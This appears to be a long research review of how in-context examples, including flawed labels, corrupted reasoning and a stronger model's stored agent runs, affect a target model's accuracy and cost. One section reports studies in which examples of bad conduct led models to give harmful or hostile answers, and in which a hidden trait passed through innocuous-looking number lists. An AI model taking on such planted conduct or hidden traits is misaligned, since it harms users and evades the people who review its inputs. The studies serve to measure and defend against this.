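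Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy. After further training on prompts padded with irrelevant text, the small model Olmo-3-7B reasoned at almost its normal length with the plays in its prompt, but its accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

Given these results, some of the AIME losses that Wang and colleagues attribute to copying may instead come from the model checking its work less when the prompt is long. One of R1's examples adds about 7,000 tokens to the prompt, and they did not compare it with unrelated text of the same length. Rodionov and colleagues did not test worked examples, so neither study shows how much each cause contributes.

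Very short examples can suppress reasoning too. Ariel and colleagues studied 29 open models with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. When asked for just the final answer to a GSM8K question, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens 44% of the time, and most of these longer replies contained reasoning. Five examples with bare answers cut the share of longer replies to 4% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers then began each answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, so that it could not reason with or without examples. With this limit, the same kind of examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. This suggests that the examples helped slightly, but that the reasoning they suppressed had helped more.

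On BIG-Bench Hard, five such examples seemed to add 21.7 points when the models were free to reason. Most of that gain came from the answer format, as with the GSM8K flaw. It fell to 1.4 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

Other reports describe similar effects. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples that gave only answers lowered scores in mathematics and science, possibly because the models copied the format and answered directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that demonstrations can limit the length of a model's reasoning on hard problems, so its developers test such problems without demonstrations.

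### Results with newer models

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that examples from datasets significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. The most advanced of these models also scored lower with model-written examples than with no examples. The paper attributes this to distraction, because the models adapt to the style and format of the examples when they need little guidance. In *Absurd World* (2026), which uses puzzles set in altered versions of the everyday world, a newer version of R1 solved every puzzle without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules of the puzzle.

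Chung and colleagues had better results with many short solutions from datasets. The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B got better at mathematics as the number of examples grew. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, even though it wrote 24% less reasoning. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same problems stayed about the same (76.0% with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128), but it rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on questions about detective stories. These scores start at 16 examples, so they don't show whether 128 examples are better than none.

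The two teams may disagree partly because they chose examples differently. Wang and colleagues always used the problems most similar to the test question, which Chung and colleagues found works poorly for reasoning tasks. The order of the examples also mattered for GPT-5.2, which scored 80.4% when each of 16 geometry examples led smoothly to the next and 72.7% when the same examples were in an order with abrupt turns.

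Examples still help newer models with text classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's results by 1% to 3%, and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. GPT-5.2's larger gains came on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. A model can't work out by reasoning alone where a dataset's labellers drew the line between sarcasm and sincerity, but labelled examples give it some evidence.

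## Experiments that plant errors in the examples

A generator that writes labels and solutions will get some of them wrong. To study how these errors affect the target, most researchers add errors to correct examples, so that they know which parts are false. Some of these studies found almost no harm, while in others the target's accuracy fell well below chance. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors follow a pattern and how well the target already knew the task.

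### The dispute over labels

Min and colleagues gave six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations with random labels and tested them on up to 26 datasets. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered average scores by 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. In three of four further tests, the demonstrations kept at least 92% of their benefit even when every label was wrong.

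Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that these averages hide large differences between datasets. For each dataset they fitted a straight line,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

where $y$ is the target's accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with the right label. Over 17 datasets the slope $\beta_1$ averaged 0.309, so going from all right to all wrong would cost about 31 points. On a hate-speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and on some others it was close to zero. The slope was lowest where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, since it had little accuracy to lose.

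Wrong labels also change how often each label appears. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, swapping the labels leaves most of the examples labeled hateful, and the target may simply follow the majority label. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels, the slopes shrank but did not disappear.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They used 16 examples per class on six tasks and scored the answers against the true labels, so the more closely a model followed the flipped labels, the lower its accuracy would be, down to nearly zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Most smaller models barely changed, and the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. Models with extra training to follow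 instructions were less affected by the flip. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned version never fell below the level of guessing.

These results conflict less than they seem to. With two classes, random labels are right about half the time, so the right and wrong examples cancel out, as in the odds calculation for the packing problems. The target then relies on its training, which is usually enough to classify film reviews. Flipped labels don't cancel out, because they all support the same wrong rule.

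Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, give four more reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little harm from random labels. Accuracy can stay the same while the probability of the right answer falls. The harm grows with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues used only 16. Larger models are affected more, and only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for the models even with correct labels. In Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's own tests, random labels lowered the probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the right answer on all nine tasks.

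The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Yoo and colleagues found that the slope stopped growing at about 6 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues found that only much larger models followed flipped labels. Part of the explanation may be that a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has a steep slope but is guessing rather than following the flipped labels.

### Flipped and misleading labels in newer models

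Flipped labels affect today's small models more than they affected the small models of 2022. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples.

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
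| AG News (news topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate" would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and the two always differ. The reported rate of zero therefore doesn't support the conclusion that models of this size can't learn a reversed meaning. The accuracy scores are more informative. On film reviews, Llama followed the flipped labels about half the time. On QQP, examples with flipped labels still raised accuracy by 31 points, so most of the gain from examples there can't have come from correct labels.

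Reversing a familiar label often takes many examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed far more examples to flip its sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models did badly when examples swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", and fine-tuning worked much better. But recent models can overcome strong habits when the examples are right. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples greatly improved answers about images that contradict what the models had learned in training.

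A generator is unlikely to flip every label, but it may well confuse similar categories. Bodner imitated this kind of mistake in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026). He tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chat model and decision models, which sort a text into one of several given categories by estimating how likely each one is. For each new text, Bodner retrieved up to 20 of the most similar labelled examples. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points. The last row comes from a separate test in which most or all of the displayed examples had wrong labels.

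| Change | Jev 1.13 (main decision model) | Mean of six other decision models | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples instead of none | +7.7 | +1.1 | +12.2 |
| 30% of labels changed to a similar category | −7.0 | −12.6 | −11.7 |
| Wrong labels all name one category instead of several | −13.8 | −6.3 | −10.2 |

Jev lost 3.9 points when the wrong labels were drawn at random from all categories, but 7.0 when they came from similar categories. This difference supports the theoretical prediction that errors that push in the same direction do more harm than the same number of scattered errors. For four of the six other models, giving examples with 30% of the labels wrong was clearly worse than giving none.

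In a further test, deleting correct examples lowered Jev's accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them, so the wrong labels did harm beyond the loss of the correct ones. The damage also grew faster than the number of errors. With three correct examples in the prompt, mislabelling one, two or all three lowered accuracy by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 points respectively.

Perplexity's Decider Flash was an exception on a set of Scottish lease clauses. Its score fell from 98.9% to 28.0% when it received three correctly labeled examples, but was 96.9% when the same examples had wrong labels. Bodner has no explanation for this.

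### False labels inside the network

A model that gives a wrong answer after reading false examples may still have computed the right one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined this by reading out a prediction at each layer, as if the model had stopped there. Predictions from early layers were about as accurate with false labels in the prompt as with true ones, and accuracy fell only in later layers. They traced part of the fall to attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Disabling a few of these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

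*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of bad prompt, in which all eight examples have the same label. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% right on test items from the other class. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were the same, but 0% when all eight were. In a small Llama model, the right answer was ahead in nearly every case at the middle layers and in none by layer 14. In another small model, replacing the activity of three attention layers with activity from a correctly labeled prompt restored 98% of the lost probability.

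The evidence that the Llama model's middle layers encoded the correct answer before later layers lost it is weaker. With balanced, correct labels, its final accuracy was only 49%, so later layers lost many right answers in that condition too. All the test items came from one class, so a readout that always leaned towards that class would appear perfectly accurate in the middle layers even without any information about the items.

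Liu also used five nonsense words as labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer. A generator's labels can therefore limit which answers the target gives. If the generator never uses a category, the target may not use it either, even where it would have chosen that category without the examples.

### Wrong reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested whether explanations have to be correct. They gave GPT-3.5 random wrong answers to the example questions and had it explain them. They then used the wrong answers and explanations as the model's five demonstrations.

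| Test | Step-by-step prompt, no examples | Explanations of right answers | Explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 54.4 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| MedMCQA (also medical exams) | 51.1 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| StrategyQA | 45.6 | 59.7 | 59.1 |

Correct explanations raised GPT-3.5's score on MedQA by 5.2 points, and explanations of wrong answers raised it by 5.0. The errors did little harm, but this also suggests that GPT-3.5 learned little from the content of the explanations. Replacing a true explanation with a false one should lower the score both by removing true information and by adding false information, so neither mattered much if the score barely changed. The gain must have come mostly from what the two sets share, such as their layout, their vocabulary and the practice of reasoning before answering. A stronger generator that is right more often would have added almost nothing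 here.

The wrong answers also didn't teach GPT-3.5 a rule. On a medical exam, a wrong B on one question has no connection to a wrong D on the next. StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers could have taught it to always give the opposite of the right answer, but five examples were apparently too few.

Errors do much more damage when the target needs the examples to learn the procedure. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples of addition in base 9. They added bad steps to the working but left everything else correct, including the final answers. With clean working, GPT-3.5 got 46.4% of new sums right. When two of ten steps were bad, it got 23.2% right, and when six of fourteen were bad, it got 6.0%. The average over three levels of corruption was 13.1%. On puzzles about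 family relations, which depend less on an unfamiliar procedure, accuracy fell only from 45.7% to an average of 32.8%.

Some of the steps added to the base-9 problems, such as 13 + 8 = 21, are correct in base 10 but have no role in the calculation. GPT-3.5 may therefore have failed to follow the procedure without learning anything false about arithmetic. Obviously irrelevant steps, such as a remark about the number of oceans, lowered the score less, to an average of 32.1%.

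The effect of planted errors also depends on the number of examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 40 worked examples for each of several tasks, then corrupted either the reasoning or the final answers before giving the examples to weaker models. The errors made little difference with four or five examples, but with 40, accuracy roughly halved on school arithmetic and on questions about dates. On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, inverted answers did the most harm because they formed a simple rule, while corrupted reasoning had little effect.

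The arithmetic result doesn't contradict the idea that scattered errors cancel out, even though the researchers replaced the right answers with random numbers. They replaced all of them, so there were no right answers to outweigh the wrong ones. Forty solutions whose answers don't follow from their working also share a pattern, because they all show that the answer need not match the working.

Examples can hurt performance even when they contain no mistakes. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distractions to logic problems and shuffled their premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.3% and Qwen2.5-72B lost 4.9%, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their usual score. Larger models thus seem less affected by such changes, though earlier studies found them more affected by wrong labels. The two findings are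 compatible because, unlike these changes, a wrong label is evidence about the task.

### Copying from similar examples

Retrieving examples that resemble the test question makes errors in those examples more harmful. The Auto-CoT paper showed this with mistakes that GPT-3 made itself. Without examples, GPT-3 failed 128 of 600 arithmetic problems. It still failed 46.9% of those 128 when given examples it had written for similar questions, but only 25.8% when the examples were for random questions. A model that gets one problem wrong tends to make the same mistake on similar ones, so retrieval collects several examples with the same error, which makes the error look like the correct method.

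Auto-CoT draws its questions from different clusters to prevent this. If the errors gather in one cluster, at most one or two demonstrations will contain them. This loses some of the benefit of using similar examples, and it works only if most clusters are free of systematic errors. A generator that always rounds to the nearest whole number would make the same mistake in questions about vans, jars and eggs, even if those questions were in different clusters.

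Lyu, Min and colleagues (2023) described the copying effect in their paper on Z-ICL, a method that pairs real sentences with random labels. To reduce the effect, they used sentences found near a similar sentence in the source text, rather than the similar sentence itself. They also replaced the labels with synonyms so that the target couldn't repeat a label word.

Similarity makes correct examples more useful too. In Bodner's study, similar examples beat random ones with the same labels by 1.8 points on Jev. Errors had a far larger effect on Banking77, where putting wrong labels on the retrieved texts turned 277 of 800 answers from right to wrong and fixed 9. Wang and colleagues also think shared wording led reasoning models to copy steps from long traces.

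Some models copy from a similar example even when every example is correct. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task from made-up words. Each prompt defines endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many" and shows three of the four combinations of size and number. The model has to produce the fourth. If that is the word for many big things, a model that applies the definitions joins the endings for "big" and "many", while a model that copies reuses an ending from the closest example, which describes one big thing.

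Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split. Pythia-12B, an older open model, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. In models that copied, blocking attention to the closest example had a larger effect than blocking attention to the word in the question that called for a new ending. In the others, the reverse was true.

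The developers of OLMo-2-7B released versions from throughout its training. In these, the word in the question became the stronger influence after 336 to 630 billion tokens, but accuracy rose above guessing only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Replacing 3% of a model's further training text with documents of the same form also taught it the task, but the skill did not carry over to other tests of combining rules.

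This study did not plant any errors, so it doesn't measure how often the copying models would repeat a generator's mistake. But it suggests a simple test for anyone who plans to retrieve similar examples, which is to see whether the target copies from a correct neighbour when the question calls for something else. If it does, it will probably copy from a wrong neighbour too.

### Whether behaviour passes as well

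A model that writes examples could also pass its behavior on to the model that reads them. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) gave three leading models examples of bad conduct in one narrow area, then asked them about unrelated matters. The models gave harmful or hostile answers 2% to 17% of the time with 64 examples, and up to 58% of the time with 256. The bad conduct in these examples was obvious, though, so a person or model reading them could have removed them.

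*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where reading the examples would not reveal the trait behind them. A model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, wrote lists of numbers with no visible connection to it. Another copy of the same original model took on the preference when the researchers fine-tuned it on those lists, but not when they put the lists in its prompt. Fine-tuning also failed to transfer the trait between different base models. Lists of numbers contain much less than ordinary prose, so the prompt result can't rule out subtle influence from prose examples. But it does weaken the assumption that whatever passes through training will also pass through a prompt.

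### Which errors a filter can catch

Most filters work on some errors and are useless against others.

| Filter | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known answers | Wrong final answers | False steps that end in the right answer |
| Majority vote over the generator's attempts | Occasional slips | Mistakes the generator repeats every time |
| Check by a second model | Mistakes only the generator makes | Mistakes both models make |
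| Check by a person | Any error the person recognises | Everything in the examples nobody reads |

The corrupted examples in the study by Zhou and colleagues cut accuracy on base-9 sums by more than two thirds, yet an answer check would have passed every one of them. The filter that Zhao and colleagues use is even weaker when the supplied answer is wrong, because it then passes a persuasive defence of that answer.

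Voting works well against random errors. If a generator gets a problem wrong 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority of five attempts is wrong only about 16% of the time, and less often if the wrong answers differ from one another. But voting doesn't remove an error that the generator makes on every attempt, such as rounding 18 / 8 to 2 vans. Errors of this kind do the most harm, and the agreement among all five attempts makes the wrong answer look certain.

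Voting over the target's answers helps less when the examples contain errors, because the bad examples stay in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that voting raised GPT-3.5's score on base-9 sums from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean examples, but only from 13.1% to 18.5% when the examples contained false steps. Asking the model to revise its answers didn't help much either. Giving it one clean example and having it rewrite the corrupted ones by comparing them with the clean one worked better, with an average gain of 17.8 points across the tasks.

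A second model helps check labels only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the generator's, so a model from another family is safer. The target is a poor checker. When Bodner dropped examples whose labels the target, Jev, disputed, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 80.2% without the filter. A target may dispute correct labels on the problems it finds hard, where it most needs examples.

In the same study, checking a random tenth of the labels recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points that Jev had lost. Checking the examples that the system retrieved most often recovered 1.0. These gains are small because the harm was spread over the whole collection, so checking a tenth of the labels could be expected to recover only about a tenth of the loss.

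### Planted errors and natural ones

A generator's own mistakes are usually plausible, are concentrated on hard questions, and may come with fluent reasoning. Planted errors such as random labels and swapped arithmetic signs have none of these features. Bodner's similar-category labels are more like a generator's mistakes, and they reduced Jev's performance nearly twice as much as random labels did. Studies with random errors may therefore underestimate the harm from a generator's mistakes.

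Few studies use natural errors, meaning those the generator makes on its own. Auto-CoT and the study by Wan and colleagues do, but each uses the same model as generator and target. Wan and colleagues found that Gemini gained from its own solutions only after they removed the wrong ones. Ning and colleagues saw a target copy a faulty step from a stronger model's program, but didn't count how often this happens. Saha and colleagues lowered a target's accuracy to about chance, but they used a teacher that gave deliberately misleading explanations of the test questions themselves, so their result doesn't show how natural errors in examples would affect accuracy.

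The missing test would give the target model a stronger model's uncorrected examples, then the same examples with only the errors fixed. The difference in score would measure the total harm from the errors. If the target were copying the stronger model's mistakes, its new wrong answers would match that model's more often than two models' wrong answers usually do.

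## Agents that retrieve a stronger model's recorded runs

An agent handles a task in many steps, reading what its environment returns, reasoning, and acting at each one. The record of a run, called a trajectory, can serve as an example for another model. Only some of the decisions in a long run are relevant to the decision that model faces, so a system that reuses runs has to find both the right run and the relevant part of it.

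*In-Context Distillation with Self-Consistency Cascades* (2025), an earlier version of Sarukkai and colleagues' paper, reports the fullest test of this approach with a strong generator and weaker targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 500 practice tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 147 in AppWorld, the set of chores across apps. The targets, GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.3-70B, then attempted 134 new tasks in ALFWorld and 168 in AppWorld.

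### One decision in a kitchen

Suppose the agent has to put a heated egg on the dining table, an invented task similar to many in ALFWorld. Before the agent acts, the system finds the six stored goals most similar to this one and puts Sonnet's plans for them in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then writes its own plan to find an egg, heat it and take it to the table.

A few steps later, the agent is holding an egg, and its latest reasoning is that it needs a microwave. A small embedding model has turned every stored goal, plan and piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the agent's goal $g$, plan $p$ and reasoning $r$ with those of each stored step:

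$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\cos(g, g') + \cos(p, p') + \cos(r, r')}{3},$$

where $\cos$ is close to 1 for lists that point the same way. It takes the six best matches on ALFWorld, or three on AppWorld, and cuts out a window of three to five steps around each. One window might show Sonnet carrying a potato to the microwave and heating it. GPT-4.1-mini reads the windows and the record of its own run so far, then writes some reasoning and one action, such as "go to microwave 1". The environment responds, and the search starts again.

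Searching at every step saved money but did not make the target more accurate. When the system retrieved whole runs once, at the start, success stayed at 87% on ALFWorld and fell from 55% to 54% on AppWorld. The cost rose by 26% on ALFWorld and 60% on AppWorld, because the target had to reread the irrelevant parts of each run at every step.

### Success rates with examples alone

In this table, the target takes every step itself. Scores are the percentage of tasks completed.

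| Target | Test | Alone | With examples | Generator alone | Recovered gap | Percent of generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | ALFWorld | 18 | 87 | 89 | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AppWorld | 28 | 55 | 83 | 49% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ALFWorld | 50 | 87 | 89 | 95% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AppWorld | 11 | 32 | 83 | 29% | 39% |

The last column shows the measure the paper reports. On ALFWorld the two measures differ little, because both targets nearly caught up with Sonnet. The remaining two points amount to about three tasks. On AppWorld, the recovered gap is lower than the paper's measure, by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 10 points for Llama.

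The two targets started 32 points apart on ALFWorld and finished level. GPT-4.1-mini must have lacked something that the examples could easily supply, possibly the list of commands, which ALFWorld accepts only in a fixed form. In an earlier study, *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) left the commands out of the ALFWorld prompt and relied on the examples to show them. If the later study did the same, GPT-4.1-mini had to guess the commands when it had no examples.

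Two other results fit this explanation. Retrieving a single window per step raised GPT-4.1-mini from 18% to 75%, and the next five windows added only about 12 points. In the previous study, the older GPT-4o-mini scored 73% when it could retrieve only from 18 human-written runs. So any competent runs might have produced most of the rise on ALFWorld, with Sonnet's runs adding perhaps 15 points. This estimate is rough because it compares two different models. A zero-shot prompt that listed the commands would have given a better estimate.

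### When the generator takes some of the steps

The full system adds the fallback, in which Sonnet takes over a step when the target's three proposed actions differ. On AppWorld, where different code can do the same thing, GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether the three proposals are equivalent. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the target.

| Test | System | Success (%) | Steps taken by Sonnet | Cost, as a share of Sonnet's |
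|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Examples only | 87 | 0% | 43% |
| ALFWorld | Fallback only | 63 | 10% | 42% |
| ALFWorld | Both | 96 | 4% | 42% |
| AppWorld | Examples only | 55 | 0% | 15% |
| AppWorld | Fallback only | 41 | 21% | 30% |
| AppWorld | Both | 66 | 22% | 29% |

The most useful comparison is between the last row and the one above it, which used only the fallback. Sonnet took about the same share of AppWorld steps in both, so the 25-point difference must come mostly from the examples.

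On ALFWorld, the full system did better than Sonnet alone, which scored 89%. Sonnet's score rose to 94% when it was given its own stored runs. The examples alone closed 91% of the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and that higher score.

### The break-even point

At the prices of October 2025, Sonnet cost \$0.059 per ALFWorld task and the full system cost \$0.024. Recording 500 runs cost 500 × \$0.059 = \$29.50. The system therefore pays for its recordings after

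$$N^* = \frac{\$29.50}{\$0.059 - \$0.024} \approx 843 \text{ tasks}.$$

AppWorld tasks cost more, so the system breaks even sooner there. The 147 recordings cost about \$87, and each new task saves \$0.42, so the savings cover the cost of the recordings after 207 tasks.

This calculation counts a cheap failed attempt as a saving. On AppWorld, an attempt by GPT-4.1-mini costs about 5 cents without examples and 9 cents with them. Dividing by the success rates gives 18 cents per completed chore without examples and 16 cents with them, compared with 71 cents for Sonnet. None of these figures includes the user's losses from a botched chore.

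GPT-4.1-mini's input tokens cost less than a seventh of Sonnet's, but the saving on ALFWorld is small because GPT-4.1-mini reads about 62,000 tokens per task with examples, while Sonnet reads 16,000. The cost would be higher if the examples didn't also shorten GPT-4.1-mini's runs, from 27 steps to 12 on ALFWorld and from 19 to 12 on AppWorld.

Sarukkai and colleagues do not account for prompt caching, the discount providers give when the beginning of a prompt repeats from one call to the next. They expect caching to lower their costs further. But their system puts new examples near the beginning of the prompt at every step, which would lose much of the discount. Sonnet's prompt only grows at the end, so caching might help Sonnet more. Caching could also make a single retrieval at the start cheaper than a new search at every step.

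The cheap model with examples was better value than a mid-priced model without them. GPT-4.1-mini with examples completed 55% of AppWorld tasks at 15% of Sonnet's cost, while GPT-4.1 without examples completed 51% at 56% of Sonnet's cost. Examples might have improved GPT-4.1 too, but the study didn't test this.

### More examples, larger stores and harder tasks

Adding more windows to the prompt soon stopped helping. On ALFWorld, success reached 86% with four windows and stayed between 86% and 88% with six to ten. On AppWorld, success varied between 52% and 57% with three to seven windows, a difference that could be due to chance, since there were only 168 tasks.

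Larger stores improved results and lowered the cost per task. The target reads the same number of windows however many runs are stored, and better matches let it finish in fewer steps. With 100 stored runs, GPT-4.1-mini completed 84% of ALFWorld tasks, three points less than with 500. Its cost per task fell from 58% of Sonnet's with 20 runs to 43% with 500. AppWorld has only 147 practice tasks, so nobody knows how large a store would have to be before results on that benchmark level off.

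AppWorld sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. The paper breaks down results by level only for the version with the fallback, so the scores in the middle column partly reflect steps taken by Sonnet.

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With examples and fallback | Sonnet alone | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 51 | 91 | 96 | 89% |
| 2 | 48 | 29 | 70 | 85 | 73% |
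| 3 | 63 | 6 | 43 | 71 | 57% |

The system gained 40, 41 and 37 points at the three levels, so it helped almost as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. It recovered a smaller share of the gap on hard tasks because GPT-4.1-mini starts further behind on them. When the researchers sent every level-3 task to Sonnet and kept the system for the rest, success rose to 78%, at 71% of Sonnet's cost. This routing requires knowing in advance which tasks are hard.

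### Operations that no example showed

To find out why the target, GPT-4.1-mini, still failed with three examples per step, Sarukkai and colleagues examined AppWorld tasks that it failed and Sonnet completed. They had a third model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare the two runs to find the decisive step, where the agents were in a similar situation and Sonnet made the better choice. Gemini then read the examples that the target had at that step and judged whether they explained the failure. The paper describes one failure as a gap in coverage, meaning that no retrieved example showed the operation the target needed.

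The task was to remove a set of songs from a Spotify queue. Sonnet deleted them from the back of the queue to the front, so that the positions of the songs it still had to delete didn't shift. One of the target's three examples showed how to fetch the queue, but none showed how to delete from it, and the target failed.

This kind of diagnosis is open to doubt. The prompt asked Gemini what in the examples led to the failing action "or what did the examples fail to teach", and almost any failure fits the second half. Sonnet also deleted the songs without seeing any examples, so an equally plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini lacked the ability to work out the method. And Gemini examined only failures. If the target often succeeded at operations that its examples didn't show, missing examples would explain much less. A direct test would be to add a run that shows the missing operation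 and see whether the target then completes the task.

The practical advice differs between the two explanations. If the store has gaps, more varied practice tasks will help. If the target can't work out anything it hasn't seen, the store has to cover nearly every operation that will come up, and the method suits only repetitive work.

### Learning from its own runs

These results don't show that the runs had to come from a stronger model, because the study didn't test GPT-4.1-mini with its own runs. The previous study by Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian used no stronger model. GPT-4o-mini started with a store of a few runs written by people. It retrieved runs from the store as it attempted practice tasks, and added each of its own runs that succeeded. The table shows success rates on new tasks, in percent. InterCode-SQL tasks involve writing database queries, and Wordcraft is a game about combining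 elements into new ones.

| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written runs only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| With its own successful runs | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Best version with selected runs | 93 | 82 | 72 |

The larger GPT-4o scored 88% on ALFWorld with the human-written runs, so GPT-4o-mini gained as much from its own experience as it would have from an upgrade. GPT-4o-mini had already reached 84% after 100 practice tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini also scored 84% with 100 of Sonnet's runs. This match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different target models and only GPT-4o-mini had human-written runs to start from. Still, it gives no sign that a stronger model's runs help more on ALFWorld than a model's own.

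A weak model that rarely succeeds has trouble filling a store, though. At its zero-shot success rate of 28%, GPT-4.1-mini would complete about 41 of AppWorld's 147 practice tasks. It would complete only about 6% of the hardest tasks, so its store would consist mostly of easy ones. The human-written runs mattered for the same reason. When Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian removed them on Wordcraft, the agent did worse, and 4,000 practice tasks didn't make up for the loss. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by taking its runs from scripts supplied with the test environments, because models without training or examples perform poorly there. A stronger model may be most useful for starting a store, to which the weak model could then add its own successes.

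### Runs that succeed and still mislead

Even a successful run can contain bad decisions that the agent later recovered from. GPT-4o-mini's stores varied noticeably in quality although each held only successes, and adding certain runs lowered its scores. To find the good ones, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian scored each run $\tau$ by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, o_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

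where $f_i$ is how many times the agent retrieved the run during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A run that the agent retrieved six times in a successful task and twice in a failed one scores 6/8, or 0.75.

A run could score well because the agent retrieved it on easy tasks. To reduce this problem, the researchers built five stores and kept the highest-scoring successful run for each practice task. This raised success on Wordcraft from 64% to 72% and on InterCode-SQL from 79% to 81%. The score doesn't depend on which model recorded the run, so the same method could identify which of a strong generator's runs a particular weak target can use.

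Such a filter may have been more necessary for Sonnet's stores. The 147 AppWorld practice tasks produced 147 stored runs, which suggests that the failed runs were kept. If Sonnet failed as often on the practice tasks as on the test tasks, about 25 of the AppWorld runs and 55 of the ALFWorld runs were failures. The prompt still described all the examples as coming from successful episodes.

A target can't be relied on to ignore bad runs. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a model's output repeated a stored trajectory 16.3% of the time when the model saw only the problem, and 34.3% when it also saw the trajectories without their scores. Repeats of the worst trajectory rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while repeats of the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. The trajectories were apparently attempts at the same problem, which makes repeating them easier than carrying a mistake over to a new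 task.

### Examples without a record of success

*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) used only PaLM-2, an older Google model, with no stronger model to generate examples and no signal that a run had succeeded. In one version of the method, the model first explores a website without a goal. It then writes an instruction that would fit what it did, and follows that instruction from the start. It repeats the writing and following for up to five rounds, until it judges that the instruction and the run match. At test time, the system retrieves the pairs whose instructions are most similar to the new one.

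On ten web tasks that were hard for PaLM-2, these examples raised its average score from 46.8 to 61.0. The gain was much smaller on ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools such as databases and calculators. The researchers broke the examples into parts to see where that gain came from.

| Examples in the prompt | ToolQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| Chosen at random | 38.0 |
| Retrieved, but with the instructions shuffled among the runs | 41.4 |
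| Retrieved, with the right instructions | 42.2 |

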